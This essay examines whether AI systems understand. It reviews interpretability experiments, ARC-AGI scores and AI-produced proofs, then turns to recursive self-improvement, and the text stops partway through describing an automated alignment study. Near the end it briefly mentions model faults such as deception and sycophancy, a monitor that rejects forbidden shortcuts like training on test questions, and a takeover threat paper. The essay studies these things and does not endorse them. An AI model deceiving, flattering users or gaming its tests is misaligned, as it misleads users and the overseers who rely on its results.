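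A weakness that is hard to find may still be very easy to use. Wang and colleagues needed a lot of computing power to find the ring trick, and Pelrine then used it by hand against a different program, Leela Zero. A criminal could similarly search for a flaw in a freely available system and try it on a company's private one. Tseng and colleagues found that blocking any one known attack took fairly few resources. They suggest that a defender might do better by updating the system while attackers are still learning to beat it.

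The competence side's third premise, that people can arrange the conditions in which a machine works, is weakest in this kind of contest because the attacker arranges some of the conditions too. Understanding would help if it let a system recognise a new version of an old trick, but it would not protect the system from every trick, since fraudsters also fool people who understand banking.

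## What researchers find inside language models

Language models may understand some things, although people on the competence side often grant that AI systems understand nothing, because their argument doesn't require understanding. If understanding a subject means having an internal model of it, whether a system understands is partly an empirical question, since researchers can look inside the system and alter what they find. They have found internal models of some subjects and collections of shallow rules for others, sometimes in the same system.

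### Predicting the next word

Developers first train a language model to continue text. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives the model the start of a passage. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the program adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. To write something, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Developers then turn the model into a chatbot by training it further on example conversations and on people's ratings of its answers.

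The simplest program for predicting words, an n-gram model, counts which words follow each phrase in its training text. If "dog" followed "The best pet is a" 60 times and "cat" followed it 40 times, the model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. Language models can't be simple tables of such counts, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, so most long passages that users type are new. But some people think language models still do much the same thing on a huge scale. On this surface-statistics view, they handle new passages by combining many correlations between words, none of which captures what the words are about.

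Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, describe a 2022 survey that asked people who work on language processing whether they agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some nontrivial sense". Of 480 people, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Sceptics said that models learn the form of language without its meaning. For instance, a model can use the word "tickle" correctly but has never felt a tickle. Their opponents pointed to models' high scores on tests of reading and reasoning.

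Those scores could be misleading. In one test, the program reads an argument that people with felony convictions should be able to vote. The argument mentions someone who stole a car at 17, and the program must choose between the statements that car theft is a felony and that it is not. BERT, an early Google language model, did almost as well as people on such questions. Researchers then found that words like "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they removed this pattern from the test, BERT did no better than guessing. But Mitchell and Krakauer left open whether correlations on a large enough scale might amount to a new, nonhuman form of understanding.

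Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued the same year that good prediction requires understanding. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) reports his example of a detective story. To predict the murderer's name, a model has to work out who lied, who had a motive and what happened. Sutskever calls text a "projection of the world", so on his view predicting it well means modelling that world.

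The argument is stronger for a perfect predictor than for an actual one. Information theory measures the surprise of an outcome as −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. If five suspects are equally likely, the murderer's name carries log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of surprise, and solving the case removes nearly all of it. But a novel might have 100,000 tokens averaging 3 bits each, or 300,000 bits in total, so solving the murder improves the total by less than one part in 100,000. Following the plot also improves predictions on other pages, which makes the full benefit larger, but a model could still predict novels very well without being able to work out who the murderer is.

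It would also be wrong to infer that a model trained to predict words can do nothing more sophisticated. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this inference the "redescription fallacy" because it confuses the task that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. For example, evolution selected for leaving offspring, but it also produced humans who can do algebra.

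### Understanding as prediction and compression

The philosophers Matthieu Queloz and Pierre Beckmann hold a version of the model-based account in which the internal model must let a system predict and compress data about its subject. They argue that people care about such models because the concept of understanding serves as a proxy for robust competence, which takes far longer to observe directly. For example, passengers can't watch a pilot deal with every possible emergency, but an examiner can ask the pilot why a wing stalls.

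They describe a learner as trying to make this sum as small as possible:

L(D|M) + λ × L(M)

D is the data and M is the model. L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the model. L(D|M) is the number of bits needed to record the data for someone who already has the model, which equals the data's total surprisal under the model. The number λ sets how much simplicity matters compared with accuracy.

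Queloz and Beckmann use the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who spent two decades recording the positions of the planets. Listing 1,000 positions at 30 bits each would take 30,000 bits. Johannes Kepler found that the planets move in ellipses. If his laws and the details of each orbit take 2,000 bits, and each position's difference from the prediction takes 5 bits, the total with λ = 1 is 2,000 + 5,000 = 7,000 bits.

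A rival could draw a curve that bends to pass through every one of Brahe's points. Its L(D|M) would be zero, but describing all the bends might take 30,000 bits. If λ were zero, this curve would score better than Kepler's laws, although it would predict next month's positions very badly because it has copied every error in the observations. The goal is low surprise at future data, but a learner has only past data, so the λ term discourages it from copying the errors. With these invented numbers, Kepler's laws score better whenever λ is above about 0.18.

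Compression alone is not enough for understanding. A clerk could shorten Brahe's catalogue by rewriting it in shorthand, but the shorter version would capture only patterns in the notation and wouldn't help anyone find Venus. Similarly, a language model might have compressed patterns in the wording of its training text or patterns in the world that the text describes.

Human understanding tends towards a few principles because people need models small enough to remember, explain and teach. Developers mostly train neural networks to predict accurately, so Queloz and Beckmann expect them to reach what they call "opaque understanding", in which a model predicts very well but is too complicated for anyone to state. They put many current systems in this category. Opaque understanding differs from competence because it involves a claim about the system's insides, which researchers can test, although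 someone on the competence side might say the two are the same.

### A bridge, a board game and a circle

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) sort the evidence into concepts, facts and principles. Most of it comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers.

Language models represent words as long lists of numbers, which are like positions on a map. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* gives a simple example with two axes, how deadly an animal is and how fast it is. A rattlesnake might be at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). The essay uses this map of meanings to argue against Searle, whose rulebook dealt only with the shapes of symbols. Real models use thousands of axes, and a concept usually corresponds to a direction across many of them. Researchers call this direction a feature.

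In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature became active when the bridge appeared in pictures or in text, across several languages and descriptions, and responded only weakly to similar things. The researchers then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was. It answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its towers and cables, instead of saying that it had no physical form.

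Millière and Buckner explain that an internal state represents something only if it carries information about it and the system uses that information. The responses to text and pictures support the first condition, and the change in behaviour seen in the odd reply supports the second. So the model had connected many descriptions of the bridge to one internal concept. That is a fairly small part of understanding bridges, and researchers still argue about how reliably the method used here finds a model's real features.

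The best-known experiment on facts uses Othello, a board game in which players trap lines of each other's discs and flip them to their own colour. In 2023 a team led by Kenneth Li trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on nothing but lists of moves. The team left a quarter of the possible openings out of the training, but the model still made legal moves in games that began with them. The team then trained small extra networks, called probes, to work out the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The best probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the team altered the internal record of a disc's colour, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board. Othello-GPT had apparently built an internal model of the board from the lists of moves and was using it to choose its own moves.

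But a model of this kind may track only what its task requires. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took a network that could predict Othello moves and trained it to report the whole board. The boards it reported often contained errors, but they frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true boards. The network had learned "enough of" the board to predict which moves were legal.

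Beckmann and Queloz illustrate how a model can learn a principle with a small network that a team led by Neel Nanda trained in 2023. The network learned to add numbers on a loop of 113, as a clock adds hours on a loop of 12. On this loop 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The network soon memorised the sums in its training set but did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the set, its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%.

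When the researchers took the network apart, they found that it was turning numbers into angles. In simplified form, it gave each possible answer c to the sum a + b a score of

cos(360° × k × (a + b − c) ÷ 113),

where k is the number of times the numbers wind round the circle. For 55 + 71 and c = 13, the angle is a whole number of turns, so the score is 1, the highest possible. With k = 1, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, which is too close for comfort. With k = 40, it scores −0.61. The network added up the scores for five values of k, so that only the right answer did well on all of them.

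Networks switched consistently to the general method only when training penalised large internal numbers. This penalty acts like Queloz and Beckmann's λL(M), since it discourages storing many memorised answers. The network began as something like LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances, and became something like EQUATION. The change was less sudden than it looked, because the general method had been forming while test scores were still poor. The scores jumped as the memorised answers disappeared.

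This is the clearest evidence of the three, but it comes from a tiny network with a single task. Large models seem to use messier methods. When a Claude 3.5 model added 36 and 59, one part estimated the sum at around 92, while other parts computed that its last digit was 5. Combining these gave 95, which is a sensible way to add, though probably nobody taught it to the model.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

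Kepler could predict where a planet would be but not explain why, and Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a law of gravity. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network could also go from predicting orbits to explaining them. They trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers on 10 million simulated solar systems. It had the same basic design as a language model but predicted a planet's next position instead of the next word. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, even in solar systems it had not seen.

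The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet. Anyone who knew Newton's law would need very few examples, because under that law force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers gave the network the true forces for 1% of the points in our solar system, but it predicted the rest poorly.

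In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best fit the network's force predictions in each of five samples of simulated solar systems. It found a different formula for each sample, all of them nonsense. In one, the force did not depend on distance. When they repeated the search on the predictions of a second program that had the true masses, positions and velocities, they got Newton's law every time. They conclude that the network had learned separate rules of thumb that worked for orbits but not for forces.

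Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the experiment's setup. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so the network had to learn that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. It learned this only roughly, and without an accurate representation of distance, it had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues gave their network ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to its training inputs so that it would learn to recover from small errors.

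They also varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100, it encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, it encoded the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. A standard approximation in physics suggests why:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration.

The first two terms on the right continue the planet's motion in a straight line. To correct them, the network has to compute the acceleration caused by gravity. With 100 positions, it can more easily trace the ellipse and continue along it.

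This is good evidence that transformers can represent Newton's law, but it is less reassuring about what they will learn by themselves. The network with 100 positions made the more accurate predictions, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have chosen the Keplerian one. Liu and colleagues restricted the other network to two positions because they already knew the physics. They also looked for the force inside the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network could use it in a new task. Passing the first test doesn't guarantee passing the second.

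Queloz and Beckmann count Kepler's laws as understanding, though of a shallower kind than Newton's. The Keplerian network, which has found that orbits are ellipses, therefore understands something about orbits. It does not understand gravity, and would be a poor guide to gravity's other effects.

### Good definitions and bad examples

A person who can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme can nearly always spot one, so teachers can test understanding with a few questions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) shows that such tests can mislead when given to language models. The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, about 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time, but after giving a correct definition, they failed about 40% of the time when asked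 to produce or edit an example.

GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem. It then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and when asked whether the word rhymed, it said no. "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" names this kind of failure after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

Some of the failures may reflect a lack of skill, since using a concept takes skill as well as understanding. Many people know what a sonnet is but could not write a decent one. This does not explain GPT-4o's rhyme, because the model could identify its own word as wrong. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the failure rates are out of date, but the problem with the test is likely to outlast them. Queloz and Beckmann say that explanations and similar signs of understanding are hard to fake consistently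 "at least for human agents". A language model has been trained on a great many definitions of ABAB, and can learn to repeat one without learning to use it.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) raises the strongest doubts about what goes on inside networks. It questions the belief that a network's internal representations improve as it gets bigger and performs better. The paper compares pairs of small networks that drew the same picture, such as a skull. One network in each pair had evolved on a website where visitors kept choosing the pictures they liked. The other was trained in the usual way to copy the finished picture.

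The two networks produced the same picture of a skull but represented it differently. In the evolved network, changing a single connection could open the skull's mouth and leave the rest alone. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture in arbitrary ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured" because it split information that belongs together, and "entangled" because it mixed things that should be independent. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) concludes more generally that two networks can agree on all the usual data but behave differently when someone intervenes.

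Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same fault, but their experiment does not show it. A network that draws one skull does not benefit from a general concept of a mouth, whereas a language model could reuse that concept in millions of contexts. The bridge feature suggests that models do form some concepts of this kind, but it doesn't show that the rest of the model is as well organized.

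### Several mechanisms in one model

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a language model is a "motley mix" of mechanisms, which run side by side with little central control. Some recite memorised text, some follow shallow correlations and some have captured real structure. They describe an experiment in which researchers removed the parts of a model that mattered only for particular inputs. The model got worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a passage it was given.

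Mechanisms inside a language model can also compete. Researchers have found a circuit that checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whatever the premises are about. Other parts of the model respond to whether the statements are believable, and they can override this circuit. A model readily accepts that if all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits, then all apples are fruits. It is less likely to accept an equally valid argument that uses the premise "all vegetations are institutions" to conclude that some apples are institutions.

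Millière and Buckner note that people, like language models, reason better when the logical answer is also the believable one. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can notice when logic and belief conflict and override their first reaction, and that people look for a few principles to replace many rules of thumb. In their view, current models do less of this, so a model's good answers are weaker evidence than a person's that the right mechanism produced them.

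It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a language model understands in general. A model might understand addition, have a useful but incomplete picture of an Othello board, and know rhyme schemes mainly as definitions. Even within logic, whether it understands can depend on the argument. A lawyer who tested a model on arguments with believable conclusions could easily decide that it understood logic, and then rely on it in a case where the valid conclusion was unexpected.

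## Unfamiliar puzzles and open mathematical problems

A language model can repeat a definition from its training text, but not how to win a game invented last month or the proof of an unproved theorem. Such problems are a good test of the comprehension side's second premise, that general competence needs understanding. By the end of 2026, AI systems had solved many of them. The systems may have understood the problems, but they may instead have searched through an enormous number of attempts until a mechanical check accepted one, or practised on similar problems beforehand.

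### Skill and intelligence

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that great skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence. A developer can always buy more skill by building in more knowledge or by giving the system more practice. KataGo needed tens of millions of games to become so good at Go, and it can't play chess. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form,

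intelligence = skill reached × novelty of the tasks ÷ (built-in knowledge + practice),

averaged over some range of tasks. Novelty here means how far the tasks differ from anything the system has met.

Suppose two people with no relevant knowledge reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 10 hands and the other after 1,000. By Chollet's measure, the first is a hundred times more intelligent at learning such games. LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances, scores badly however long it gets, because every new answer requires another observation. Chollet's definition is close to the ability-based account of understanding, except that it penalizes practice. He did not claim that his definition was the only valid one.

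### Coloured grids

Chollet also built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grid has green lines on a black background, and the second adds yellow to every space the green lines completely enclose. People need about 30 seconds for a typical puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests. In 2020 the best of 913 teams solved about 20% of a private set of puzzles, using a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations.

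ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from March 2025, uses puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. By December Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, a figure from ARC Prize that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

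Some of that rise probably came from practice. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, it gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or saying which colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning still described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. The foundation explains in *ARC-AGI-3* that a developer could also have a model invent puzzles of this type, solve them, and train on the solutions that pass an automatic check, repeating this millions of times. It believes that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Since Chollet's formula divides by practice, a score obtained this way counts for less.

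### Games without instructions

The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small video games, most of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Models are prompted to win the game but are not told what winning involves. In tu93, for example, the player is in a maze with guards and moving patrols. It has to find out by experiment which cells it controls, what the guards do and what ends the level.

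To score a model on a level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical person needed by the number the model needed, then squares the result. If a person takes 20 actions and the model takes 40, the model gets 25%. The foundation stops a run once the model has taken five times as many actions as the person, when the level is worth only 4%. This limit rules out methods like the one in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), which systematically explored an early version of the games and was allowed as many as 96,000 steps in one game.

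In March 2026 every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It used the adapted setup for that score and got 70.3% with the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz.

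With the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it gets too long. These changes raise scores considerably. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the standard setup because it lost its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% at its lowest reasoning setting, well above its best score on the standard setup, which it reached at its highest reasoning setting.

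The adapted setup, or harness, contains no information about the games, so The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* seems to go too far in crediting the harness for the score. Other harnesses do contain such information. One that researchers built with some of the public games in mind raised Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. Most of the skill in that case came from the researchers. The adapted harness gives a model a working memory, which the human players already had, and the benefit carried over to private games. The 100% is therefore the score of a model with a memory, and is the fairer figure to compare with people. The standard score measures something closer to how well a player without a working memory can manage with written notes.

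But the comparison with people leaves out cost. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers less than $18 for each game they completed. The comparison also leaves out any practice OpenAI gave the model on similar games, which outsiders can't measure.

### What the games show about understanding

ARC Prize also let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own code. In tu93, it began with a program for finding routes through the maze, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols move. Another program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. This is good evidence of understanding in the model-based sense, and it is unusually easy to read because the model of the game is in ordinary code rather than inside a neural network. The system that understands tu93 here is Astra together with the code it wrote. Astra could search for a route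 in its own simulation without using any actions in the game, but the route was reliable only if the simulation was right.

In the spring, ARC Prize had written that machines were still far from the kind of efficient adaptation that leads to major innovation, and it had expected the number of actions used to keep distinguishing people from AI. After GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, ARC Prize called the result a "step-function change" and agreed that the model had learned how unfamiliar games work. It still did not call Astra a general intelligence, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals. It plans to study open-ended innovation next, along with whether AI can improve itself.

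ARC Prize says it warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, so this may not be a case of moving the goalposts. It did change how it reports results, and now publishes scores for both setups. Soon after the launch, it also relaxed the human standard from the second-best of ten players, as described in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, to roughly the middle player among those who finished a level. That change does not explain the rise, since models scored under 1% by either standard in the spring. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a more basic objection, suggesting that tests in Chollet's tradition may measure skill at one class of puzzle.

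### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

Mathematicians chose their open problems for their own reasons, long before language models existed. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. Real fluids can't, so such a "blow-up" would be a point where the equations stop describing them. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

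In September 2026 OpenAI's AI agents proved that a blow-up can happen. In their solution, a smooth outside force sets a still fluid moving, and the fluid forms a vortex that gets narrower and longer and spins ever faster. The fluid's energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks. If that region were a ball whose radius halved while its speed doubled, its volume would fall to an eighth and its energy per unit of volume would quadruple, so its total energy would halve.

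According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), some groups of agents tried to prove that blow-up is impossible, and others tried to prove that it happens. About 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without friction. OpenAI's staff gave that solution to the groups working on Navier–Stokes and also passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group's roughly 10,000 agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

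Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built blow-ups by combining an infinite series of well-behaved solutions. The outside force in those constructions was not smooth enough to meet the prize's conditions. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a stronger result. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that on the same day Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis. This 167-year-old conjecture bears on how often prime numbers occur.

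### Guest lists and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A host might choose party guests under conditions such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carla stays away". 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any guest list satisfies all the conditions, when each one mentions at most three people. With 100 possible guests there are 2¹⁰⁰ lists, or about 10³⁰. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that every method's worst-case running time grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for n guests, where c is some fixed number above zero.

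In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a method that beats this limit, whatever the value of c. A time of 2^√n, for example, would beat it. Going from 100 guests to 400 would then only double the exponent, from 10 to 20, instead of quadrupling it. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* explains that the new methods are theoretical and won't speed up any actual software. But hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis was true. Anthropic's model found the core of its method without human input.

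### Trusting a proof without trusting its author

All these proofs come with versions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematics. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author defines an even number as 2 × k for some whole number k and writes the two numbers as 2 × m and 2 × n. A rule of arithmetic turns 2 × m + 2 × n into 2 × (m + n), which fits the definition. If the author had written 2 × (m × n) instead, no rule would give that result, and Lean would reject the proof. Like Turing's calculating worker, the checker only has to match symbols to rules, so the result is the same whether the proof came from deep insight or repeated guessing.

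But Lean does not check that the formal statement means what people take it to mean, so someone who understands the problem has to read the statement and its definitions. If the formal version of the Navier–Stokes problem had left out the requirement that the force be smooth, Lean could have accepted a proof of a much easier theorem. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than its paper, though it still refutes the hypothesis.

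Nobody has to read the proof itself. Alpöge's is 17 million lines long, and independent mathematicians ran several different checkers on it, so a bug in one of them would not have been enough to let an error through. Claude also proved Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the famous P versus NP problem, and NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's note that "No human mathematician has checked the proof." This is the strongest support for the competence side's third premise. A person needs to understand the question, but neither whatever produces the answer nor anyone who relies on it needs to understand the answer.

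### What mathematicians miss

Mathematicians usually want more from a proof than certainty. Impagliazzo told AFP that he would have much preferred a human to refute his hypothesis, because people share the thinking behind a solution, which is often worth more than the solution itself (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*). Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". Five days before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that a company might solve Navier–Stokes by running a huge private search while adding almost nothing to mathematics (eChai, *The Navier-Stokes Week AI*, 2026).

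People can sometimes recover the understanding afterwards. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Campante argues in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less* that experts who can do this will be in greater demand.

These complaints are about whether a proof helps people understand, which is a separate question from whether the machine understood it. An ugly proof does not show that its author was confused, since many people understand things they explain badly. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* makes clear that Tao was talking about some earlier, easier problems, whose solutions resembled existing work, when he compared the AI to "a really clever student who has memorized everything for the test".

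### Understanding, search or practice

Search helped with Navier–Stokes, and Lean makes search much more useful because it can check proofs automatically, so 9,999 failed proofs do no harm if one works. But search also needs good judgement. Suppose a proof requires 100 correct choices in a row. An agent that chooses correctly half the time would succeed about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so even 10,000 agents would almost certainly fail. An agent that is right 90% of the time would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts, which 10,000 agents could make in a few tries each. At 99%, one agent would succeed more than a third of the time. Real agents can also go back and correct mistakes, which this calculation ignores, but search still can't do much for an agent with poor judgement.

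That judgement could come from practice on similar problems. The agents could read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work, and OpenAI says it can't rule out that anonymised data from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of its products helped improve its models. But the organisers of First Proof, a challenge in February 2026, chose ten research questions that were unlikely to be in any training data, and AI models solved more than half, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Access to the right paper isn't enough to solve a problem either. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes a problem he left open in 2016. GPT-5.5 made little progress on it, but about a month later OpenAI sent him a solution that starts from his paper and gets past the limits of his method.

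The best sign of understanding in mathematics may be OpenAI's disproof, in May 2026, of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model used progressively richer number systems while keeping the scale within each one fixed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, the mathematician Will Sawin wrote that it was not obvious to any human why this would work. However, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Both could be right, since good mathematicians often succeed by seeing that a known tool works in an unexpected place, which is understanding in the ability-based sense. Nobody has yet shown what happened inside the model, so the evidence for understanding in the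 model-based sense is weaker than it is for tu93.

Which explanation is right matters a good deal for forecasts, though not for someone who only needs a theorem to be true. If mechanical checks account for most of the success, similar leaps should come in programming, and perhaps in the search for better AI designs, but not in work that a person has to judge. If understanding accounts for most of it, the leaps should spread to nearly everything, which they have not done so far. In the same month that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, neither it nor Fable 5.2 met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its own employees. This is also a problem for the comprehension side's third premise, that gains in understanding lead to general competence, because a system that can work out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people still can't reliably write a research report.

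## AI systems that do AI research

AI systems that cannot yet write a reliable research report already do part of the research used to improve AI. The comprehension side singles out this work in its first premise because it could lead to self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a more capable one. The premise leaves open whether a machine must understand AI to improve it, and whether improvements would come faster or slower with each round.

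### Good's argument

In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, put the argument into premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than anybody, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Slightly simplified, the argument runs:

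1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He adds that a nuclear war or a decision to stop could prevent any of these steps.

Neither version mentions understanding. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine by what it can do, and Chalmers stipulates that intelligence means behaviour alone, to set aside objections like Searle's. If understanding means ability, an ultraintelligent machine would understand machine design more or less by definition. But the argument doesn't require the machine to have an internal model of how AI systems work or to be conscious.

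*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good's loop could run through many AI agents, people, automatic tests and data centres, so it doesn't require a single program that rewrites itself. The paper also warns that AI doing a growing share of the work is not enough to show that the loop sustains itself.

### Must a system understand its own design?

Some writers have added understanding to the argument. Around 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky described a "seed AI", a program designed to understand itself, change its own code and use each improvement to make the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits him with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement".

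In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch offers a reason why understanding might matter. He contrasts the knowledge that evolution creates in genes, which works in the situations that selected them, with good explanations, which often apply far beyond the problems they were meant to solve. If he is right, a machine that improved itself without explanations might keep finding small changes and miss the large ones.

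The people who design AI would not pass a strict test of understanding. They know how training works but mostly can't say how a trained network reaches its answers, and they have still made language models much better by trying changes and measuring the results. Evolution involves no understanding, yet it produced human designers. That took billions of years, but human researchers have at least some idea which changes are worth trying. The practical question is how much trial and error can achieve at a useful speed.

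### Improvement by search

A search generates variants of a system, scores them, keeps the best and starts again from those. Suppose one variant in 100 makes a model 1% more efficient. Seventy such gains would double its efficiency, since 1.01⁷⁰ is about 2. Testing about 7,000 variants would therefore be enough, even if nothing in the process represented why any of the changes helped.

Language models can suggest changes to a program that are much better than random ones. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, starts with a program and a way of scoring it. Google's Gemini models propose edits, a computer runs and scores each edited program, and the best versions become examples in later prompts. One of its edits made a calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, searched for improvements to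 an AI agent's code. The agent's score on a test of fixing software bugs rose from 20% to 50%, although the language model inside it stayed the same.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used a similar loop for safety research. They picked ten faults in small, freely available language models, including deception and sycophancy, which is giving in to a user who is wrong. For each fault:

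1. Four AI agents read the literature and write a survey.
2. Five other agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and a shared leaderboard. Each picks a training method and writes it up as a short paper.
3. A monitor reads the code and rejects forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
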